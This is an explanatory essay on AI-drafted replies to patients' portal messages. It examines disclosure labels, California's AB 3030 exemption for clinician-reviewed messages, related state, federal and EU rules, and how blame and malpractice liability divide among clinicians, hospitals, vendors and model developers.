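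"Written by Dr. T." is accurate about the advice in the reply drafted from notes, but it overstates the doctor's part in the wording. UC San Diego's line understates the clinician's part in such a reply because it leaves out that the clinician decided on the advice before the software wrote anything. "Edited" is also true only if the clinician changed the draft.

The disclosure "Software drafted this reply, and Dr. T. sent it" would be true of all four versions. The hospital can confirm both facts because its software records them. Patients might find the disclosure cold, since it includes no promise that anyone read the draft. But a hospital that wants to promise more needs a way to know the promise is true.

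An automatic label saying that software drafted the reply can be wrong if it depends on which button the clinician clicked. If a clinician opens the draft by accident and deletes it, as some in the Dutch study may have done, the reply will carry the label even though the software didn't write it. If a clinician reads the draft and then types the same advice into a blank reply, the reply will carry no label.

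### A label that follows the editing

A hospital could avoid some of these errors by varying the label with the amount of editing. A message might be labeled "drafted by software and sent without changes" or "drafted by software and edited by Dr. T.", or have no label if the clinician had replaced nearly everything. The first label would be reliable because software can easily check whether the sent message matches the draft exactly.

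Deciding when a clinician has edited a draft enough that it needs no label is harder. Changing a dose would barely affect a measure of word overlap. Any cutoff would also misclassify some messages. If the Dutch study's cutoff for mostly new replies had determined which messages needed a label, many patients would have received a good deal of AI-written text without being told.

Clinicians would also adapt to such a label. One who didn't want a message labeled "without changes" could add "Best wishes" to have it labeled "edited". Biro's simulation suggests that patients would be wrong to take "edited" as proof of a careful check. A clinician who carefully read a short, correct draft and rightly left it alone would get the less flattering label.

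Clinicians could instead choose the label themselves before sending. If choosing took three seconds, it would use an eighth of the 24 seconds a draft seemed to save at NYU Langone. Busy clinicians would probably click the same label every time.

A simpler scheme would base the disclosure on how the clinician used the software. If the tool has one button for drafting a complete message and another for turning notes into a message, it can add "Software turned Dr. T.'s notes into this message" when the clinician uses the second. This would take none of the clinician's time, and the patient would learn who decided on the advice, which probably matters more to her than how many words the clinician changed.

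### What California's AB 3030 requires

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), which has applied since January 1, 2025, was written for AI messages to patients. It covers health facilities, clinics, solo physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about a patient's clinical information. Wrigley explains in *California AB 3030* that patients stay in health facilities, such as hospitals and nursing homes, for 24 hours or more, while clinics treat outpatients. The duty falls on whoever provides the care, so a company like Epic doesn't take it on by building the tool.

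*Patient clinical information* means information "relating to the health status of a patient". The lisinopril reply clearly qualifies. Scheduling, billing and other clerical matters, such as "Your appointment is on Thursday at nine", don't count. A message offering a patient with chest pain a visit in three weeks is harder to classify because it is about scheduling but also reflects a judgement about her health.

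A message covered by the law must include a disclaimer saying that generative AI produced it. In letters, emails and other occasional messages, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. In an online chat or a video, it must stay visible throughout, and in a phone call, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. UC San Diego's disclosure comes at the end of the message, which would be the wrong place if this rule applied.

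The message must also explain how to contact a human health care provider, an employee of the clinic or another appropriate person, so under the final law the front desk's number is enough. The California Legislature's April 11, 2024 version of the bill was stricter and would have required a way for patients to communicate with a provider without AI-generated responses.

Subdivision (b) removes both requirements when a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the AI's message. This exemption covers an AI draft that a clinician reads before sending, so California doesn't require the clinic to tell the woman with the cough that AI drafted her reply.

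The law doesn't define reading or reviewing. It doesn't require the clinician to edit the draft, spend a minimum amount of time on it or open the chart. The reviewer doesn't have to be the person whose name the patient sees, so a nurse could apparently review a reply that goes out under a doctor's name.

Of the four versions of the lisinopril reply, only the one sent unread falls outside the exemption and must include the disclaimer and contact instructions. But the software can't detect whether the clinician read the draft before sending it, and the law doesn't require anyone to keep a record of the review. A clinic that relies on the exemption will therefore break the law, usually without knowing it, whenever a clinician sends a clinical draft unread. Wrigley lists possible civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for facilities and clinics, while the state's medical boards handle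 violations by physicians.

### How reviewed messages lost their label

The exemption was not in AB 3030 when Assembly Member Lisa Calderon introduced the bill in February 2024. Under the April 11 version, a clinician who had reviewed a reply "may indicate" that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it.

Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this label compulsory. Its *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) explains that disclosure should let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to instructions they receive. The committee included patient portal messages among the communications it meant. It also removed a clause that would have shielded clinicians from professional discipline for failing to disclose.

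The Assembly passed the bill on May 20 by 71 votes to 0, according to the history in Plural Policy's *AB 3030* (2024). That version would have required a label on every AI-drafted portal reply, including those a clinician had reviewed.

The Senate reversed this on June 27. The California Legislature's amended text from that date contains the new exemption for reviewed messages, followed by the section it replaced, which still required them to carry a disclaimer. Both houses passed the final bill without a vote against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28.

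The state's hospital and medical associations declared themselves neutral on the June 27 version. In their letter to the Senate, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, Farouk and Soares (2024) wrote for both associations that they understood patients' wish to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI", and thanked Calderon for the latest amendment. But because of that amendment, providers don't have to tell patients in the most common case, when AI writes the reply and the provider sends it.

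Readers can easily miss the exemption for reviewed messages. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* lists it among the recent amendments, then repeats the old rule that such messages must carry a disclaimer. Becker's summary of the law and the summary of existing law in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) both omit it. A clinician who relied on one of these might reasonably believe that California requires a label on every AI-drafted reply.

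### Whether the exemption makes sense

*California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024) reports that state medical associations supported the exemption because they feared that clinicians would otherwise be discouraged from using AI to save time. This is a weak reason if the label is automatic, since adding it takes the clinician no time. UC San Diego has added one since it launched AI drafting in 2023. The concern makes more sense if patients might write back to ask about the label, or if clinicians might avoid AI drafts because they don't want to send a labeled message.

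A better defence of the exemption is that a label is most useful as a warning that no licensed person has checked the message. If reviewed drafts carried a similar label, patients might stop noticing it and fail to distinguish a reply their clinician had checked from one sent by a chatbot. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft, since they can then omit the disclaimer. The Assembly's version would have distinguished the two kinds of message by adding to the label that a human had reviewed the draft, but a patient skimming it might have noticed only the mention of AI.

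Both arguments depend on clinicians actually reviewing the drafts. Metnick and colleagues advise health care organisations to make sure review doesn't become a "rubber stamp", and report concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. AB 3030 would not have required a label on the drafts whose errors physicians missed in Biro's simulation, as long as the physicians had read and reviewed them. The committee wanted patients to be sceptical of AI's instructions, but an unlabelled message doesn't prompt them to be, even when they have good reason because their clinician barely checked the draft.

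A later California bill, AB 1979, addresses the weakness of human review. Its author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, argued that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a biased AI model assisted them. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which supported an earlier version, describes the bill as requiring clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when they use AI's output.

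The Senate weakened AB 1979 in July 2026 by removing a ban on basing clinical decisions solely on an AI system's output. Opponents, including Epic and several hospital groups, argued that the bill was too rigid and failed to distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. Even if the bill becomes law, AB 3030's exemption would remain. The bill might improve the review of unlabelled messages, but it wouldn't require telling patients about the AI.

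### Texas and Utah

Texas has two laws that may apply to AI-drafted replies, and neither exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires a provider to tell the patient if an AI system is used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment. The disclosure must come no later than the day the service begins, except in an emergency. It must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. A general notice at the first visit would therefore be enough, and individual messages don't need a label.

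It is less clear whether this duty covers AI drafts. The phrase "in relation to" is broad enough to include them. But the content of the disclosure comes from a rule for government agencies, which requires telling people that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A patient who reads a reply that her clinician has reviewed and sent isn't obviously interacting with such a system.

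Lawyers and doctors' representatives read the law differently. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's guide, *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, concludes that the law could affect virtually any AI used in connection with care. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a narrower duty, which applies when the patient interacts with an AI system. A cautious clinic would give the notice anyway, because it costs little and penalties for a violation that can't be corrected start at $80,000. But only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a clinic has 60 days after a warning to correct the violation.

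The other Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. Practitioners must review the records that the AI creates and must also tell their patients that they use it, unlike in California, where review removes the duty to disclose.

The lisinopril draft arguably falls under this law, because "Please do not stop taking it without a visit" is a recommendation about treatment, and the software used the patient's record to write it. A reply confirming a refill probably doesn't. The law doesn't specify the wording or timing of the disclosure, so a clinic could presumably give a general notice here too.

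Utah's law is closer to California's in its effect. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) requires people in licensed occupations to disclose prominently when someone is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk way, which includes getting medical advice. But the law defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation with a consumer and produces its output "with limited or no human oversight", so a draft that a clinician reads before sending seems to fall outside it. A draft sent unread might be covered, although the patient still isn't conversing with the software in the usual sense.

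Utah's 2024 law required disclosure whenever people dealt with generative AI in a licensed profession, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Amendments in 2025 limited this duty to high-risk interactions and cases where the person asks. A patient who asks must do so clearly, and the clinic must then tell her whether she is dealing with AI or a human. The law doesn't require the clinic to explain who drafted a message that a human sent.

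Other states have concentrated on therapy. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws specifically about AI in mental or behavioural health, according to the American Medical Association. A 2026 California bill on psychotherapy, SB 903, would allow some professional uses of AI if the client consents. Consent is a stricter condition than notice, and it suits therapy because the relationship is much of the treatment.

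### Federal proposals and the European Union

Congress could override some of these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would probably not affect AB 3030, because that law regulates how clinics use AI rather than how companies develop it.

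Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted a Senate draft bill to include a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The override might cover rules about messages from a clinic, depending on how the final text defines a state AI law. If it did, and Congress did not replace those rules, patients in Texas could lose a right to be notified that they have had since 2025.

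The main EU rules on disclosure are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which set August 2026 as their starting date. None of them clearly requires a hospital to tell a patient that AI drafted a message from her doctor. One requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. With a drafting tool, the clinician is the one interacting with the system and already knows that it is AI.

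Another rule requires developers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. The rule may well apply to a tool that writes whole replies. But a mark that only a machine can read doesn't inform the patient, and a clinician's edits might remove it.

Under Article 50, organisations that use AI must label text for human readers only if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest. A hospital's web page about flu vaccines could fall under this rule. A private reply about one patient's cough does not, because it is neither published nor addressed to the public, so the hospital doesn't need the rule's exception for text that a human has reviewed.

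The EU exception requires human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility for the publication. California's exception, in AB 3030, requires only that a licensed person read and review the message, not that they take responsibility for it. Other European rules, such as those on data protection and patients' rights, apply separately and may require hospitals to explain how they use patients' information.

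### Guidance from professional bodies

Medical boards and professional associations can ask more of clinicians than the law does. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US physicians, published guidance on AI in clinical practice. It recommends that boards require physicians to be transparent about their use of AI, according to the Medical Board of California's analysis. The California board still supported AB 3030 after the Senate exempted reviewed messages.

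The American Medical Association's principles on AI also make transparency a priority, as Metnick and colleagues note. But a general commitment to transparency doesn't settle whether patients should be told in each message or when they join the portal, or whether a clinician should use "written by" or "reviewed and edited by". Longhurst and colleagues wanted professional bodies to answer these questions. Until those bodies do, most hospitals can decide for themselves whether to tell patients anything about a draft that a clinician has read.

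## Who answers for what the message says

A patient who is harmed after following a message may want an explanation, an apology or money, and she may have to get them from different people. A person is *answerable* for a message if others can properly ask them to explain and justify what it said. They are *blameworthy* if they did something wrong and deserve criticism or resentment for it. They are *liable* if the law requires them to pay compensation. A clinician covering a colleague's inbox may have to explain a message they did not help write, and an employer may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even though the managers did nothing wrong.

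On the simplest view, the person who signs a message is responsible for everything in it and takes any blame or legal consequences. Many doctors seem to accept this. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusts a machine's judgement and loses a patient to suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault."

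### Giving one's word

The philosopher Richard Moran makes the best argument for the simple view. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he argues that people who tell someone something take responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. This is the *assurance view* of testimony. According to Peter Graham's review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, the speaker openly and freely vouches for the statement, and intends the listener to recognise this and gain a reason for belief from it. Vouching also gives the listener a right to complain if the speaker can't back the statement up.

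In Graham's example, someone who sees a friend walk to the fridge for a beer has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If the friend tells her there is beer, she can also complain to the friend if there is none. The woman with the cough can't check advice about lisinopril for herself, so she depends heavily on her clinician's word. Her husband, reading over her shoulder, has the same reason to believe the reply, because he knows she could hold the clinician responsible for it. But on Moran's view, only she has the right to complain.

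A language model probably can't vouch for what it writes. According to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), making an assertion takes a kind of respect for the listener that present models aren't capable of. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, are less sure, and think the idea that chatbots make assertions deserves to be taken seriously despite weighty objections. The dispute matters little for portal messages, because even a model that could make assertions has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. The clinician has both, and the patient can phone and ask to speak to them.

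Moran also separates two ways of being sincere, believing what one says and having the justification one claims to have. A clinician who skims the lisinopril draft may honestly believe that the patient can safely keep taking her pills. But nobody has asked the patient about swelling, so the clinician lacks the justification that the patient thinks the reply offers.

Graham accepts that people sometimes give assurances of this kind when they tell someone something, but doubts that they always do. Small children, for example, tell their parents where their toys are without guaranteeing anything. The objection matters little here, because medical advice from one's own clinician is among the clearest cases of vouching.

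Moran's account therefore supports part of the simple view. The clinician who presses send is answerable for the whole message, including any sentence they didn't read. Others may be answerable too, and the clinician may not deserve all the blame. If a shop assistant assures a customer that a ladder is safe and it collapses, the assistant has to answer for the assurance, but that doesn't excuse the company that built the ladder.

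### A reply that does harm

Suppose the woman with the cough also has slightly swollen lips. She blames something she ate and doesn't mention them. Her clinician reaches her message at the end of a long day, glances at the draft and sends it unchanged eight seconds later. The woman reads "Please do not stop taking it without a visit" and takes her pill the next morning. That evening her throat swells shut. An ambulance crew saves her life, but the lack of oxygen leaves her with brain damage.

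The clinician knew, or should have known, that lisinopril can cause dangerous swelling, but didn't know about her lips. They controlled every word of the reply and could have prevented the harm by asking one more question. Eight seconds is long enough to read a 29-word draft, but not to open the chart and think. Although the clinician didn't choose how many messages arrived that day, most people would still blame them, and probably more harshly if they approved drafts this way every evening.

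The health system knew less about this patient than the clinician did, but much more about the risk. If one approved draft in 10,000 leads to serious harm, a clinician who approves 20 a week would see one case in about ten years and might conclude that the drafts are safe. A health system with 500 of these clinicians would see one every week. The health system also sets staffing levels and decides which messages get drafts. It could have limited drafts to refills and paperwork, or added a fixed warning about swelling to every reply about lisinopril.

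The health system could answer that its drafts prevent more harm than they cause, because tired clinicians also write dangerous messages without them. If that is true, turning the tool on may have been the right decision. The health system would still owe some explanation to the patient who was harmed, and it could compensate her far more easily than she could bear the loss.

The record vendor controlled what the model received from the chart and how the draft looked on the screen. It could have blocked the sentence "I have reviewed your chart" until someone had opened the chart. It could also have told the model to ask about swelling whenever a patient on this kind of drug reports a new symptom. The hospital has some of this control too, since the NYU Langone team rewrote its own prompts. The vendor's blame depends largely on whether it knew from customers' logs how often clinicians send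 drafts unchanged within seconds.

The model's developer was furthest from the patient. It built a general-purpose system and could not have foreseen this reply. But it could have found out that its models tend to answer when they should first ask a question, as the small models in the Dartmouth study did, and it could have trained them to do better or warned its customers. That would make it partly responsible for a pattern of omissions, but hardly for one clinician's eight-second review.

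At a conference in November 2026, Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health questioned whether a single AI service could fairly be responsible for a patient's whole outcome when many organisations contribute to it (Health Data Management, *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients*, 2026). The same reasoning applies to the clinician, who is also only one contributor.

### The responsibility gap

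With so many contributors to a message, perhaps nobody did enough wrong to deserve the blame. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. The paper starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.

The maker of an ordinary product hands control to the user through the instructions. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division of responsibility breaks down when a machine learns. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the software had changed since it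 left the factory, and nobody in the building could have predicted what it would do. A *responsibility gap* exists when a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve blame.

AI drafts fit this description only in part. Although nobody can predict the exact words of the next draft, a hospital can test a version of the model before using it and estimate how often its drafts leave out an urgent question. People can be responsible for accepting a known error rate even if they couldn't foresee a particular error.

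Matthias also considers having a human expert check the machine's work, using the example of software that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist, but rejects the idea because, with an expert available every time, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Hospitals that use AI drafts rely on clinicians to check them in this way, and Matthias's objection shows why the arrangement is unstable. A clinician who checks each draft thoroughly has the control that Matthias requires but saves little time, while one who skims can still change the message but doesn't know enough to decide whether to.

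That doesn't create a gap in responsibility in the lisinopril case, because the clinician could have found out about the swelling by asking and chose not to look further. The hospital could also have known that clinicians were skimming. Several people each did something wrong, and the difficulty is dividing the blame among them.

There would be a real gap in responsibility only if the people involved had been more careful. Suppose the clinician asked about swelling, the patient said she had none, and she then reacted badly because of a rare condition that no test had revealed. Matthias compares such cases to a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance. A compensation fund could likewise pay injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, but it couldn't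 give them the explanation they might still want from someone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) instead aim to prevent responsibility gaps through *meaningful human control*, which requires more than a person's presence at the final step. For portal messages, clinicians would need enough time and information to make a real decision about whether to approve a draft.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame for a machine's failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried that the wrong person would take it. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the front end of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, though, the person protects the reputation of the technology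 and of the organisations behind it.

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room didn't directly display the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging and that the designers had built a control room in which the operators couldn't see what was wrong.

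A clinician who approves AI drafts sees a confident reply, but the screen doesn't show which parts of the patient's record the model never received. If the message leads to harm, the hospital can truthfully say that a licensed professional approved it, and the public may not look into it further.

Unlike the operators, who had to diagnose a complicated failure from misleading instruments, the clinician only had to remember a well-known danger of a common drug. "Crumple zone" would better fit a clinician who asked about swelling but missed a reaction from ten years ago, recorded in a scanned letter that neither the model nor the screen showed. The clinician in the lisinopril case deserves some blame, so the term fits them only if they end up with all of it.

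Defenders of the simple view can reply that nobody forces clinicians to use drafts. Clinicians can open a blank reply with one click, and in the American pilots they ignored most of the drafts they saw. Doctors also spend years learning to supervise other people's work. A doctor who signs a letter drafted by a trainee answers for it, and telling the patient that the trainee wrote it would not be much of an excuse.

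Comparing the model to a trainee works well for answerability but less well for blame. A trainee has usually met the patient, can mention doubts and can explain what they left out. Over several months, the supervisor learns which mistakes the trainee makes and where to look for them. The mistakes a model tends to make can change overnight with an update the clinician may not know about.

If a trainee's letter leaves out a question about swelling, the trainee is partly to blame, because they should have known to ask it. A model can't take that share of the blame, and some of it should go to the companies that trained and supplied the model, rather than all of it to the clinician.

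A supervisor's blame also depends on the workload. If a hospital asked one doctor to supervise forty trainees and the doctor missed a mistake, most people would blame the hospital at least as much as the doctor. The same is largely true when a clinician chooses to use an AI draft and misses a mistake in it, if the hospital planned its staffing on the assumption that clinicians would use drafts.

### What a court would ask

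*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes the outline that US and German malpractice law share. The patient has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

The duty would be easy to establish in the lisinopril case, since the woman was the clinician's patient and the clinician answered her question. Whether there was a breach depends on the *standard of care*, which is what a competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. An expert witness would probably testify that a competent clinician asks about swelling. The clinician might point to the crowded inbox, because the standard takes account of available resources. But the patient's lawyer could reply that the message could have waited until morning or a nurse could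 have phoned the patient.

Causation might be the hardest part to prove. The patient would have to show that she would probably have mentioned her lips if the clinician had asked, and that stopping the pills or going to hospital that day would have prevented the injury. The defence could argue that this kind of swelling sometimes continues after the last dose. If the patient can't prove causation, the clinician won't be liable, even if clearly at fault.

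*Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts post about AI-written notes, describes the overall risk as low because each claim requires several things to go wrong. The AI has to make a significant error, the physician has to miss it, the note has to fall below the standard of care, and the error has to injure someone. This is unlikely in any one case, but the risk adds up over many visits, as it would over many messages.

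No court appears to have ruled on harm from an AI-drafted portal message. The nearest decisions concern other tools. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) that many vendors' contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendations and include broad disclaimers of liability.

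According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a German court held two doctors who ran a company responsible for false claims made by the company's chatbot, regardless of what data it had been trained on. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The case was about misleading commercial practices, not malpractice, and the court allowed an appeal. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision.

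A California lawsuit, *Winters v. OpenAI*, may show whether patients can sue a model's developer directly. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the plaintiff alleges that health guidance from ChatGPT contributed to a near-fatal emergency, and the case tests whether product liability law covers a chatbot's design. A ruling against OpenAI might not help the woman with the cough much, because the plaintiff got the guidance directly from ChatGPT, not through a clinician.

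### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have given invented cases to people acting as jurors. The largest recent US experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in another, according to Medicine@Brown (2025).

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when an AI caught a problem that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed and 78.7% in a case about a chest scan showing lung cancer. When the AI also missed the bleed, only half sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study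 finds* (Brown University, 2025).

The lisinopril case most resembles the one where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, since neither the draft nor the clinician raised the question of swelling, so jurors might be fairly lenient. But the radiologist had examined the scan, and a jury that learned about the eight seconds might be much harsher. The results also suggest a drawback of software that checks drafts for errors. If it had warned the clinician about the missing question and the clinician had sent the reply anyway, jurors would probably have been more likely to side with the patient.

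A follow-up experiment tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 mock jurors who read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had again detected. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already in hand, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That figure was 53%, still a majority, when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the result. Clinicians who jot down their own answer before reading a draft might also be judged less harshly, though few would have time to do so.

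Tacconelli and colleagues asked about treatment instead of diagnosis. They analyzed responses from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. The dose was either standard or unusual. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

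When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to matter. German physicians also rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31). Following an AI therefore seems to protect doctors mainly when its advice matches ordinary practice. The lisinopril draft sounded like ordinary practice but left out a question that ordinary practice requires, so these results give little reason to expect that the clinician would be protected.

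These experiments suggest whom people tend to blame, but none involved messages to patients, and real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. In a 2025 article that Bettelheim quotes, Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They thought that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. This is some evidence for Elish's crumple zone, though physicians may sometimes deserve the larger share of the blame.

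### What professional bodies say

Official statements about AI in medicine used to focus on the physician. A lawyer told Medical Economics that several states, through their medical boards or by statute, make the medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Under that rule, the clinician in the lisinopril case would be responsible for the reply.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has begun to argue for spreading responsibility more widely. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses.

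About two weeks later, Bettelheim and Owens report, the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also wants hospitals and other organisations that require clinicians to use a particular product to be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

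The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in this outcome. Its position also has to fit its other policies, under which AI should be an assistive tool that physicians oversee. The two are consistent if using a tool as intended includes overseeing it properly. But then the shield wouldn't protect the clinician who approved the lisinopril draft in eight seconds, because the tool's makers intend clinicians to review each draft.

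The rule about required products might not help either, since most hospitals let clinicians start with a blank reply. The hospital's strongest pressure on the clinician was the workload, which the rule doesn't cover. The AMA's proposals would do more for a careful clinician whom the software misled, for example by leaving an allergy out of a chart summary.

### Whether a label moves responsibility

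An AI label could shift some responsibility to the patient if it gave her a way to protect herself. But the label wouldn't have told the patient who received the harmful reply that her swollen lips might be linked to her pills. The sentence "If your face or lips swell, call 911" would have protected her far better.

A clinic could add to its label that AI-drafted messages may contain errors, and try to use that as an excuse. On the assurance view, the excuse fails because the clinic is asking the patient to rely on its word while declining to give it. Moran discusses how odd it is for a speaker to assert something and add that they don't believe it, since this undercuts the suggestion that they have good reasons for the claim. "Keep taking your pills, but it's possible nobody checked this advice" is odd in a similar way. Graham notes that people can hedge an assertion but not an assurance,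 so a clinic that doesn't want to vouch for advice about a patient's pills shouldn't send it.

A clinician can honestly express uncertainty about a medical claim by writing, for example, that lisinopril "may be" causing the cough, and the patient can see which claim is uncertain. A warning about AI errors applies equally to every sentence, so the patient can't tell which ones the clinic vouches for.

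Notices of this kind have already moved liability between companies and doctors, since the Alabama developer's licence did roughly what a label would do. That may be fair, because a doctor is better able than a patient to check a machine's output, but only if the doctor has time to check it. Otherwise each organisation can pass the warning to the next one down, until it reaches the person least able to act on it.

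A label can also make a hospital's legal position worse. If the harmful reply had carried UC San Diego's line, which says a named physician reviewed and edited the message, the hospital would have made a false statement about its own safeguard, and the patient's lawyer could prove it from the log alone.

### Records that would show what happened

To divide responsibility fairly, investigators would need to reconstruct how the message came about. A hospital could keep:

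- the draft as the clinician saw it, and the version of the model that wrote it
- the parts of the patient's record that the model received
- every change the clinician made before sending
- the times at which the clinician opened the message, opened the chart and pressed send
- the number of messages waiting and the number of staff on duty

The draft would show whether the model left out the question about swelling or the clinician deleted it. The model's input would show whether the vendor's software failed to include something important. The timings are evidence of how careful the clinician was, and the workload figures are evidence of how careful the hospital was. Without the workload figures, a log would make the clinician look worse than they deserve, because it would record eight seconds of inattention but not the ten hours of work before them.

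Much of this information already exists, since researchers in the live pilots compared drafts with sent messages and timed replies from the record system's logs. Patients may struggle to get it. A Washington State trial judge ruled that a patient had no legal right to the audio recording behind an AI-assisted note because it served an "administrative purpose", according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A hospital could say the same about a draft. The cases differ because a draft sent unchanged is also the message itself, but the logs look more administrative than the audio did.

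AMA policy calls for AI tools to have "transparent, auditable data" demonstrating their safety and efficacy, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Such data could show how often drafts miss something urgent, but not who missed it in a particular message.

The main objection to detailed logs is that they are also a way to monitor staff. A manager could rank clinicians by reading time and question the slow ones about productivity or the fast ones about safety. Reading time is also a poor measure of attention, since an experienced clinician may need only five seconds for a refill request, and clinicians who knew they were being timed could wait before pressing send.

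A hospital could limit these problems by keeping individual timings sealed unless a patient complains or comes to harm, and by giving managers only totals for each clinic. Managers could still see from the totals whether clinicians in a busy clinic were approving drafts faster than anyone could check them. The sealed records could also help clinicians, because if the hospital blames the person who pressed send, the log of that day's inbox may be the best evidence that others share the responsibility.
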